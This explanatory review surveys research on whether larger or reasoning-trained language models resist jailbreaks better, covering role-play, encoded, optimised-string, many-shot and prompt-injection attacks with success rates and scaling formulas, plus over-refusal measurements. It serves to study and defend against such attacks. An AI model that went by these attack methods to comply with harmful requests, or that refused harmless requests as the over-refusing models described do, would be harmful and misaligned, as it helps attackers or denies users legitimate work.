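# Evidence that scale and reasoning-based safety training make language models' refusals harder to break

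## What does it mean for a refusal to be robust, and why might capability help or hurt?

Developers train language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Many models refuse when the request is blunt. Refusal robustness is how well a model keeps refusing when the user tries to make it comply by rewording the request, disguising it or arguing.

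Researchers disagree about whether models become easier or harder to break as they improve, partly because "improve" can refer to either capability or scale. Capability means measured performance on general tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems. Scale means the number of parameters, which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The two usually rise together, but a well-trained small model can outperform a larger one.

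### How a model comes to refuse

During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents and picks up harmful knowledge in the process. It learns to refuse mostly during the safety training that follows. In the simplest form of safety training, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its parameters until it responds in the same way. They then usually add training by reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this technique well established but warn that the ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

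A model trained this way never sees the rules behind the ratings and has to infer them from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes some jailbreaks and some needless refusals to this weakness. The paper's method teaches a model the text of its safety specification (the written rules on what to refuse) and trains it to reason over that text before answering.

Many developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model, collect the attacks that work and train the model to refuse them. Formally, they look for the model f that minimises the average of max over t in T of L(f(t(x)), y), where x is a request, y the right response, L the error and T a set of disguises. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that developers cannot include every disguise in T because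 they don't know them all in advance, so they train against today's attacks and attackers find new ones.

### What a jailbreak is

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave a definition that still serves. There is a request P that the developer trained the model to refuse, and the attacker submits a modified version P′ in the hope of an on-topic answer to P. Most such modifications fall into a few broad classes, and attackers often combine them:

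- Optimised strings: a program searches for characters that make compliance more likely when added to the request. The result often looks like gibberish.
- Disguised or encoded requests: the attacker puts the request into a cipher, a rare language or scattered fragments.
- Role-play: the attacker asks the model to speak as a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply.
- Persuasion over several turns: a person, or another model, argues, reframes and escalates, sometimes by appeal to a good cause.

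Wei and colleagues attributed jailbreaks to two failures of safety training. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets safety against the other aims. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs because pretraining covers far more ground than safety training does. For example, a model may be able to read a cipher even though its safety training included no harmful requests written in one. Both explanations remain hypotheses. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the exact reasons for these failures as poorly understood.

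Their experiments show that a model's resistance to one class of attack reveals little about its resistance to another. They tried about 30 attacks with 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own tests. A role-play attack that worked on 75% of the requests to OpenAI's GPT-4 never worked on Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Yet for every request, at least one attack got a harmful answer out of Claude.

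### Two rates that need each other

The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get harmful help from a model, so lower is better. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

Suppose a developer retrains a model, and its attack success rate falls from 10% to 2% while its over-refusal rate rises from 3% to 30%. If one request in a hundred is an attack, then out of 10,000 requests the retrained model gives harmful help 2 times instead of 10, and refuses 2,970 harmless requests instead of 297. The model may be no better at telling attacks from harmless requests, and may just refuse more of everything. Either rate alone can be brought to zero, attack success by refusing every request and over-refusal by answering every request.

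Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some of their results, on a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky:

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
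| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.032). Airavata, for example, refused two in five harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Within a single model, stricter refusals usually still reduce helpfulness somewhat, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes the two measures as in tension. But models also differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so evidence that capability helps should show attack success falling while over-refusal holds steady or falls too.

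The number of attempts matters as much. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, for example, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be about 64%. A developer reporting the rate per attempt and a tester reporting the rate over fifty attempts could therefore give very different figures for the same model, both accurate. Bengio and colleagues put sophisticated attackers' success rate at about 50% within ten attempts, which would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt if all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

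Requests rarely all have the same chance of success. An average success rate of 2% could also come from a model that always answers one request in fifty and never answers the rest, in which case repeating every request fifty times would still yield 2%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw the effect of this variation between requests in Llama 2 models. When they made the models' sampling more random, the average success rate for a single attempt barely changed across most settings, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose because more requests gained a small chance of getting through.

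They also criticized a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and a rival 31% on the same model. For the 89% figure, a request counted as broken if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the 31% figure used only one response per request. In their own test, sending undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with highly random sampling, broke 83% of them.

Another model usually judges whether a response counts as harmful help, and its errors affect the measured success rate of an attack. If the true success rate is a, the expected measured rate is TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts successes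 on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A gap of that size between a small model and a large one could therefore be an artefact of the judge.

### Why capability might hurt, and why it might help

A model needs some skill to follow a disguised request, so a more capable model can be easier to attack this way. When Wei and colleagues put their requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3% of them and unclear responses to 91%, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was low mostly because it could not read the requests, and its safety training contributed little. Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow, because each new ability gives attackers another channel that safety training may not cover. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large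 Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about reasoning models, which write out their intermediate thinking, or thinking trace, before they answer. A successful attack on a strong model may also be more useful to the attacker. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models lose less of their performance when they answer under a jailbreak.

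The same skills could also make refusals more robust, because a model that can decode a cipher can also recognise what the decoded request asks for. OpenAI published a thinking trace in which its o1 model decodes a disguised request, identifies the disguise as an attempt to get round the rules, and refuses. There is also a hint of this in the 2023 experiments, where two role-play attacks that each worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo worked on 75% and 50% of requests to GPT-4. The two models differed in safety training as well as capability, so the comparison does not show which made the attacks less effective.

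Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to respond safely under attack. The model must be able to separate the parts of its input, so that it does not mistake text in a document for an instruction. A safety specification must exist, the model must know it, and the model must be able to apply it to cases unlike those in its training. Separating the parts of an input and applying a rule to unfamiliar cases look like general abilities, which could well improve with capability. The developer has to supply the specification and teach it to the model, so on this account a very capable model with no safety training would have no rule to apply.

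The pessimistic argument is also conditional, since Wei and colleagues held that scaling up may worsen mismatched generalisation if developers do not extend safety training to match. Their remedy was "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. They were more doubtful about competing objectives, a problem they attributed to the training objective itself and one that a larger model would still have.

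### Three claims that need different evidence

"More capable models are safer" can mean that size alone helps, that size makes safety training work better, or that reasoning helps once a developer has trained the model to reason about safety rules. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

To test whether size alone helps, a researcher would vary the number of parameters while keeping the data and training the same, ideally with no safety training. If attacks succeeded less often as models grew, that would support the claim, provided the smaller models could understand the attacks. A flat, rising or erratic success rate would count against it. Published results are mixed. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that vulnerability falls steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families, while *JailBound* (2026) reports that a middle-sized model was the most vulnerable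 in each of three model series. Models in the same family may not have had identical safety training, so these comparisons may not isolate the effect of size.

Testing the claim that size makes safety training work better requires measuring attack success in a small and a large model, each before and after the same safety training. The claim holds if attack success falls further in the large model, and equal drops would refute it. In another invented example, attack success starts at 80% in both models, and training lowers it to 60% in the small one and 20% in the large one. Size made no difference before training, but the large model's 60-point drop is three times the small model's 20-point drop. A researcher who measured only the trained models would see 60% against 20% and could easily credit size by itself.

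The choice of attacker can distort this test. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that the attacks' success rate drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A study that uses the same attacker against increasingly capable targets may therefore show a gain in robustness that would disappear with a stronger attacker.

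The role of reasoning can be tested by comparing versions of one reasoning model, with and without training on safety rules, while varying how much each thinks before it answers. If the claim is right, extra thinking should lower attack success mainly in the rule-trained version, without a matching rise in over-refusal. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studied a related question and offers some support, finding that extra computation at answering time added more robustness to models that training had already made robust. If thinking lowered attack success equally in both versions, its benefit would not come from the safety rules. If the rule-trained version resisted attacks just as well with its thinking cut short, its robustness would come from the training rather than the extra thinking, even if the thinking trace suggested otherwise.

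## Are bigger models harder to break when nothing else changes?

Anthropic made an early attempt to find out whether size alone helps. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers to red-team its models, which means attacking them on purpose to expose their failures. The researchers built four types of chatbot, each with 2.7 billion (2.7B), 13B and 52B parameters:

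- Plain models had only pretraining, plus one example conversation in the prompt so that they would behave like a chatbot.
- Prompted models had 14 example conversations with helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Rejection-sampling models wrote 16 answers each time, and a separate scoring model picked out the two least harmful.
- RLHF models had further training, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, to write answers that the scoring model rated highly.

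The crowdworkers did not know which model they were talking to. They made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success after each conversation. The scoring model also rated every answer for harmlessness, and the researchers used the worst score in each conversation.

By that score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. The rejection sampling models were the most resistant overall, often because they gave evasive answers. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type.

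There are reasons to doubt the trend in the RLHF models. Their training rewarded high harmlessness scores, and the study then used harmlessness scores to measure them, so the larger models may just have become better at earning high scores. Ganguli and colleagues also trained each RLHF model with a scoring model of its own size, so the 52B chatbot had both more parameters and a larger scorer than the smaller chatbots. The human ratings are also unreliable. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on how well the attacks had succeeded was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

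A trend across three sizes is also weak evidence. If size made no difference and the order were random, the three models of one type would still get harder to attack with size one time in six. Among four independent types, at least one would show this pattern about half the time, since 1 − (5/6)^4 is 0.52. Running more attacks on the same models would measure each one more precisely, but it would not show whether another 13B model would be equally hard to attack.

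In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 pretrained models of 1B parameters, three for each of 25 sets of pretraining data, and gave each the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. Across the resulting 150 models, the choice of pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often jailbreaks worked, chance differences between pretraining runs on the same data for 32%, and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. These shares are rough (the 32% could be anything from 16% to 59%), but they suggest that a study with one model at each size can find or miss a trend by chance.

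### Models with no safety training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of sizes. The researchers mainly tested Pythia, a family of ten open research models pretrained on the same data, about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). As used in the study, these models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also tested Qwen2.5, a stronger family from the Chinese company Alibaba, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

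The smallest Pythia models are too weak to hold a conversation, let alone refuse a request in a meaningful way. Howe and colleagues therefore turned the models into classifiers, which choose between two labels, and trained them on 20,000 examples of each task. There were six tasks:

- Spam: is this email spam?
- IMDB: is this film review positive?
- Helpful: which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful?
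- Harmless: which of the two is more harmless?
- PasswordMatch: do two passwords match?
- WordLength: which of two words is longer?

Each of the three attacks adds a string of tokens to the text to make the classifier choose the wrong label. RandomToken tries random strings. GCG searches for a better string using the model's gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the error. BEAST builds a string piece by piece without access to the gradients.

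Howe and colleagues counted only the examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack:

attack success rate = (right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (right before the attack)

Counting every wrong answer after the attack would have confused weak ability with weak robustness. On IMDB, with no attack, the smallest Pythia model got 86.1% of reviews right in its worst run and the largest got 95.5%, so the smallest would have started more than nine points behind.

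The results with GCG depended on the task. On IMDB, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On Spam, it was higher against the 6.7B model than against the 123.7M model. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and the result on Helpful was unclear. Results with the other attacks were similarly mixed.

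Chance differences in pretraining cannot easily explain this unevenness, because the same pretrained Pythia models produced both the steep fall on IMDB and the rise on Spam. Size seems to help with some tasks and not others.

The computing power needed for an attack followed a more regular pattern, rising with model size in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. This is simply because the attack has to run the model repeatedly. Larger Pythia models also took more rounds of searching to reach a given success rate, but the Qwen2.5 models took similar numbers at every size.

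It is uncertain how far this carries over to refusals, because a spam classifier has a single objective, while many jailbreaks exploit a chatbot's competing objectives. However, the classifiers cover a wide range of sizes with the same pretraining data and no safety training, which is rare among chat models. Under those conditions, larger models were not reliably harder to attack.

### The exception on harmful requests

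Howe and colleagues did find one steady trend. In the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained as chatbots, including safety training, robustness rose with every step up in size from 0.5B to 14B parameters. They used GCG to attack the models on harmful requests from the StrongREJECT set, counting only requests that a model had refused before the attack. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether the model had answered.

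The researchers believe that safety training explains the difference, because larger models learn more from each example. They base this on their own adversarial training experiments, in which larger models needed fewer examples to become equally robust. The Qwen2.5 classifiers, which came from the same family but had no safety training, also fit this explanation because they showed no steady benefit from size. But the classifiers were doing different tasks, so the comparison changes both the safety training and the task.

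The small Instruct models were also worse at refusing harmful requests when no attack was used. The smallest refused 55.6% of undisguised requests, and the largest refused 98.1%. Excluding the requests that a model already answers removes its outright failures, but a model that answers 44% of undisguised requests probably comes close to answering many of the others, so even a weak attack could overturn those refusals. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how well each model had learned to refuse rather than how well it resists attacks.

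That could still be an effect of size, if the larger models learned more from the same safety training. It could also mean that Alibaba trained the sizes differently. Qwen2.5's training is only partly public, and Howe and colleagues estimate that even the pretraining differed, with 18 trillion tokens for the 0.5B model and 10.5 trillion for the larger ones. StrongREJECT also contains no harmless requests, so the larger models could have scored better by over-refusing, and the result comes from a single model family. It is consistent with size helping through safety training, but confirming that would require measuring the same models before that training.

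### Many-shot jailbreaking

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which describes an attack that worked better on larger models even though they had been safety-trained. The attack fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. It failed on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256.

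The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Anil and colleagues found that its strength follows a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples, and a lower value means that a harmful answer is more likely. C reflects how strongly the model resists at the start, α reflects how fast it learns from the examples, and K is the value's floor. The researchers fitted this curve to models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to have a higher α and so needed fewer examples to reach the same chance of a harmful answer. The same kind of curve also fitted how models learned harmless tasks from examples, which suggests that the attack relies on a generally useful skill.

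Safety training raised C but left α roughly unchanged, even when the training included the attack itself. This matters more for larger models, as the formula shows. If K is zero, reducing the value to a level L takes n = (C/L)^(1/α) examples. When C is twice L, for example, an attacker would need 16 examples for a hypothetical small model with α = 0.25 and 4 for a hypothetical large one with α = 0.5. If safety training doubled C in both, the attacker would need 256 examples for the small model, 16 times as many as before, but only 16 for the large one, 4 times as many.

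This is good evidence that larger models can be easier to break, though it comes from one model family, now several generations old. The size comparison also measured the probability of particular harmful answers rather than assessing what the models actually wrote. On Claude 2.0, placing warning text before and after the prompt cut the success rate of the 205-example attack on requests involving deception from 61% to 2%.

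*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) later reproduced the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It describes the weakness as general to models with enough parameters and a long enough context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Howe and colleagues had asked whether the attack works because of the number of bad examples or simply the length of the prompt. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared several model architectures and identified context length as the main influence. If so, faster learning from examples may be only part of the reason the attack works, and a long context window may matter more than a large number of parameters.

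### Tests on chat models since 2025

Research on ordinary chat models has not settled whether bigger models are harder to break either. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* recounts that HarmBench, a widely used 2024 set of harmful requests and attacks, found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B. Newer tests have produced conflicting results, and the kind of attack seems to matter.

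Larger models have often done worse against attacks that rely on a model's skills. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) used an attack that works through the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded more often on the larger models of a family, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the set of requests. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (2025) manipulated the conversation the model sees and found that success rose with size in every family tested except Llama 3. The paper's explanation is that such attacks exploit a model's usefulness, which grows with size. It also assumes that all models in a family had the same safety training, which may not be true.

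In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the share of unsafe answers in Google's Gemma 3 family went from 6.2% at 1B to 8.6% at 4B, 15.6% at 12B and 14.5% at 27B. The larger models tended to open with an ethical disclaimer and then give the harmful content in full. In the example the paper prints, the 1B model understood the request and flatly refused it, so its better result there did not come from confusion. In *JailBound*, the most vulnerable Gemma model was also the middle-sized one, at 12B. Since the same size did worst in two different tests, that model may have a specific weakness, which a smooth curve through the family would hide.

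Attacks using optimised strings have given contradictory results. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that GCG's success rate rose from 33.44% at 1.5B to 55.31% at 32B. The review points out that many open DeepSeek models had little safety training beyond imitating example answers, and that OpenAI's GPT models deteriorated less with size. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), by contrast, found that larger models generally took more work to break. Its attack eventually broke all 40 safety-trained models tested, which came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5B to 32B. But the average number of search rounds in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 1.95 at 0.5B to 55.61 at 32B.

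The full run of that attack suggests that size makes no difference to how well Qwen2.5 resists it, though a researcher who stopped after ten rounds would probably have concluded that size protects the model. Howe and colleagues' Qwen2.5 classifiers, which had no safety training, took similar numbers of rounds to break at every size. The attacks and tasks were different, so this comparison only hints that size helps mainly by making safety training work better.

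*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, a small single-author study by Anidipta Pal, reports the steepest fall in attack success. Pal sent each model 400 harmful requests, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The odds in the table are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The last column subtracts every reply that was neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance, in case the judge had counted confused text as harmful help.

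| Model | Plain requests answered | With a template | Odds multiplied by | With a template, minus unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 | 15.3% |

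When unclear replies are excluded, the difference between Qwen2.5's 0.5B and 7B models almost disappears, and nearly all of the improvement comes between 7B and 72B. The Llama family shows much the same pattern. However, the test conditions also changed between the small and large models. Pal ran the small models in compressed form on a free cloud processor and reached the large ones through online services, which had their own settings and possibly their own filters. The large Llama model also belongs to a different generation from the small ones. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the improvement, but the study can't show that the number of parameters caused it.

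The templates also made attacks succeed more often at every model size. They seem to have multiplied the odds of success somewhat less for the large models, but Pal calculates that this difference would nearly vanish if the judge missed a tenth of the real successes and wrongly counted 1% of the failures as successes. The larger models' advantage mostly appeared already in their answers to plain requests, as it did for Qwen2.5-Instruct on StrongREJECT. In both cases, the larger models seem to have learned to refuse better more than they gained a special ability to recognize jailbreaks.

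The meaning of "bigger" is not always clear. Cisco's *How Safe Are gpt-oss Safeguard Models?* compared OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, along with versions of both specialised in safety classification, and found that size affected resistance to attack more than the specialised training did. Cisco sells security products, and it compared only two sizes, fewer than Ganguli and colleagues did. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the larger model has 116.8B parameters and the smaller 20.9B, but they use only 5.1B and 3.6B of them for each token. The larger model is therefore more than five times the size of the smaller by total parameters, but less than one and a half times by parameters used per token.

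Some models don't follow the size trend. In Pal's test, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8B parameters, complied with 25.4% of the templated requests, less than half the rate of the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with 47B parameters, complied with 41.0%. Panfilov and colleagues found similar exceptions to their capability trend. Four early Llama models, from 7B to 70B, were much harder to break than the trend predicted. The researchers attribute this to heavy safety tuning, and later Llama models did not keep the advantage.

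## Do bigger models gain more from safety training, and does the gain outlast stronger attackers?

The early Llama models' unusual resistance suggests that heavy safety tuning can matter more than size. To study how the two interact, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained the Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers, whose larger versions had not been reliably harder to attack without this training.

### Adversarial training at different sizes

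Each round of training had three steps:

1. Attack the current version of the model, usually with GCG, the gradient-guided search for a misleading string.
2. Add 200 attacked examples to a growing pool.
3. Train the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest from 20,000 ordinary ones.

In the first round, 200 of the 1,000 examples had been attacked. From the fourth round on, 800 had been, and the researchers favoured recent examples and those on which the model did worst. They also strengthened the attack from 8 search steps to 64 during training, because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

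On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually held steady or improved, so the models had not simply learned to give every odd input the same label, which would be the classifier equivalent of over-refusal.

Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to reach the same robustness, but more compute. The compute needed to process an example grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the largest Pythia model has about 1,500 times as many as the smallest. Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds and the largest only 5, but all 60 rounds on the smallest would take about 4% as much compute as one round on the largest.

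Larger models probably needed fewer rounds partly because some were already more robust before the training. Those models kept their lead but did not widen it. In an invented example where each round halves the odds of a successful attack on every model, four rounds take a small model from an attack success rate of 80% to 20%, and a large one from 50% to about 6%. The large model reaches 20% after only two rounds.

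A head start like this weakens Howe and colleagues' explanation of the steady trend in the Qwen2.5 chatbots. Their training runs show that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but don't show that these models learn more from each example.

Efficient learning can also make a model less safe. *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 models from 8 series and found that larger models were more vulnerable to poisoned fine-tuning, in which someone slips harmful examples into the training data.

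### Attacks that the training did not include

Howe and colleagues also tested whether robustness carries over to new attacks, by training the classifiers on one attack and then using another.

Model size made no difference when the new attack was weaker. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, which builds its string without gradients, and their resistance to the two attacks was roughly proportional. They also resisted a GCG attack with twice as many search steps as any in their training.

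In one test, training only on random strings helped small models more than larger ones. It cut GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models relied on simple cues, so seeing many examples with strange endings was enough to help them. Larger models may already have had those cues and needed harder examples to improve.

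The best evidence that size helps comes from moving the attack within the text. During training, the misleading string always came at the end. When the researchers placed it 90% of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the Spam task, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The result depended on the task, however. Qwen2.5's 0.5B model stayed robust to the moved string on Spam but not on Harmless, which is much harder.

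When the attack string came before the text, no model size reliably stayed robust. The researchers ran this test only once per model because it was expensive, so the exact curves are uncertain, but the failure appeared at every size. Larger models seem to generalise further from the attacks they have seen, but these experiments showed this only for a small shift in the string's position, and real-world jailbreaks differ from one another far more than that.

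### Attack compute against defence compute

Adversarial training makes attacks more expensive, and an attacker can respond by spending more. To compare the two costs, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on training each model against the compute an attacker then needed per input to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes were logarithmic, so a straight line on the plot has the form

attack compute = A × (training compute)^s

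Here s is the slope of the line and A sets its height. With a slope of 1, an attacker would have to double their compute each time the developer doubled theirs to keep the same success rate. All the slopes were below 1, so if both sides doubled their compute, attacks would succeed more often.

With a hypothetical slope of 0.7, doubling the training compute would multiply the attack compute needed by 2^0.7, or only about 1.6. To double the attack compute needed, the developer would have to use about 2.7 times as much training compute.

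The height of the line also matters, and larger models had higher lines. With a slope of 0.7, an attack takes more compute than the training when A × D^0.7 is greater than D, where A sets the line's height and D is the training compute. This is true for any D below A^(1/0.3), so doubling A would raise the break-even point about tenfold. Howe and colleagues found that attackers have the advantage at every size they studied, but forecast that defenders might eventually win because, if the lines keep rising with model size, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than training it to resist.

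The forecast assumes that a trend among classifiers of up to 11.6 billion parameters continues in much larger models, and that attackers keep using the attack the developer trained against. The slopes got worse for the defender when the string moved to a new position, and a developer can't count on attackers to keep it in the same place.

The study may understate the defender's chances. GCG requires access to the model's parameters, which most developers of leading models keep private. It is also an inefficient way to generate training examples, and Howe and colleagues think faster methods might shift the slopes in the defender's favour. The study also compares the developer's total training compute with the attacker's compute for a single input, although the developer trains the model once and this kind of attacker has to repeat the search for every new input.

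### When the attacker becomes more capable

GCG improves only by running for longer, but people and language models can also think of better attacks. Panfilov and colleagues also worked out how an attack's success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, in a study of paired language models that first appeared as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). They had the attacking models play human red-teamers, and removed those models' safety training so that they would not refuse.

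The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models, and compared the two models' scores on a logit scale, where logit(p) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)). This scale stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. For each target, they fitted

logit(attack success) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

At the median values of k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker that scores the same as its target on the exam would succeed about 31% of the time. An attacker scoring 73% would succeed about 72% of the time against a target scoring 50%. If the two models swapped roles, the weaker one would succeed about 7% of the time.

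If this relation holds for people, human attackers will find new models increasingly hard to break, because models keep improving while people's abilities stay roughly fixed. Someone who would score 90% on the exam would succeed about 31% of the time against a model that also scores 90%, and about 8% of the time against one that scores 96%. The relation also implies that models already in use will become more vulnerable as more capable models become available to attack them.

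The forecast for people is much less certain than the finding about attackers. Each curve describes one target facing many attackers, so it directly shows what happens when the attacker improves. Applying it to future targets assumes they will have similar values of k and b, which depend on safety training as well as capability. Near the top of the exam, a few badly written questions could greatly change the apparent gap. People can also use a capable model to write their attacks.

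Evidence from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, supports the same conclusion. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human-written attacks from a public contest now rarely work on recent Gemini models. But they also report that every model they tested resisted less well as the attacking model became more capable.

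A developer can respond by training against a stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models against each other, so each side faced harder opponents as it improved. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the task requirement, a defender could earn the reward by refusing to do anything.

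The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5 and found more successful attacks than human red-teamers. OpenAI then used it in training GPT-5.6, which was its most robust model against prompt injection at the time. OpenAI still describes robustness as far from solved. The work shows that adversarial training remains useful for frontier models, but not whether bigger models gain more from it, since OpenAI did not repeat the training across model sizes. In addition, most of the attacks were prompt injections, where the model has to ignore an instruction, rather than requests it has to refuse.

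### Compute as a measure of robustness

Most jailbreak tests allow a fixed number of attempts, although one step of GCG can take far more computation than one step of a simpler attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the arithmetic operations used to run the target, the attacker and the judge. They recorded the average computation used per request by the time an attack had broken half of the requests. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, ten random repetitions and at most ten attack steps.

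They compared GCG with two attacks that need less compute. One picks from a set of ready-made jailbreak templates, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the request after each failure.

Attack compute can mislead when comparing models of different sizes, as the Qwen2.5 chatbots show. GCG needed 20 times as much compute to break half of the requests on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model. But the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute needed to run it. The larger model was still harder to break, since ten steps of GCG broke 73% of requests to it and 99% to the smaller one. Size offered little protection against the templates, the attack that needs the least compute, which worked on 94% of requests to the larger model and 99% to the smaller one.

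Ehghaghi and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu3-8B, through its training stages, starting with the base model, which had only pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught it to imitate example answers, including refusals. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The table gives the compute in trillions of operations and, in brackets, the attack success rate after ten steps.

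| Stage | GCG | Rewriting by a model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| After SFT | never reached half (31%) | never reached half (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| After DPO | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| After RLVR | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning. Each later stage made it easier to break, though it stayed harder to break than the base model. The number of parameters never changed, so training caused both the gain and the partial loss. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding the model for checkable answers may have weakened its refusals.

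These results fit the idea that safety training has to keep up with other training. But they come from one 8B model, and the tests included no harmless requests, so the later stages may have partly corrected over-refusal.

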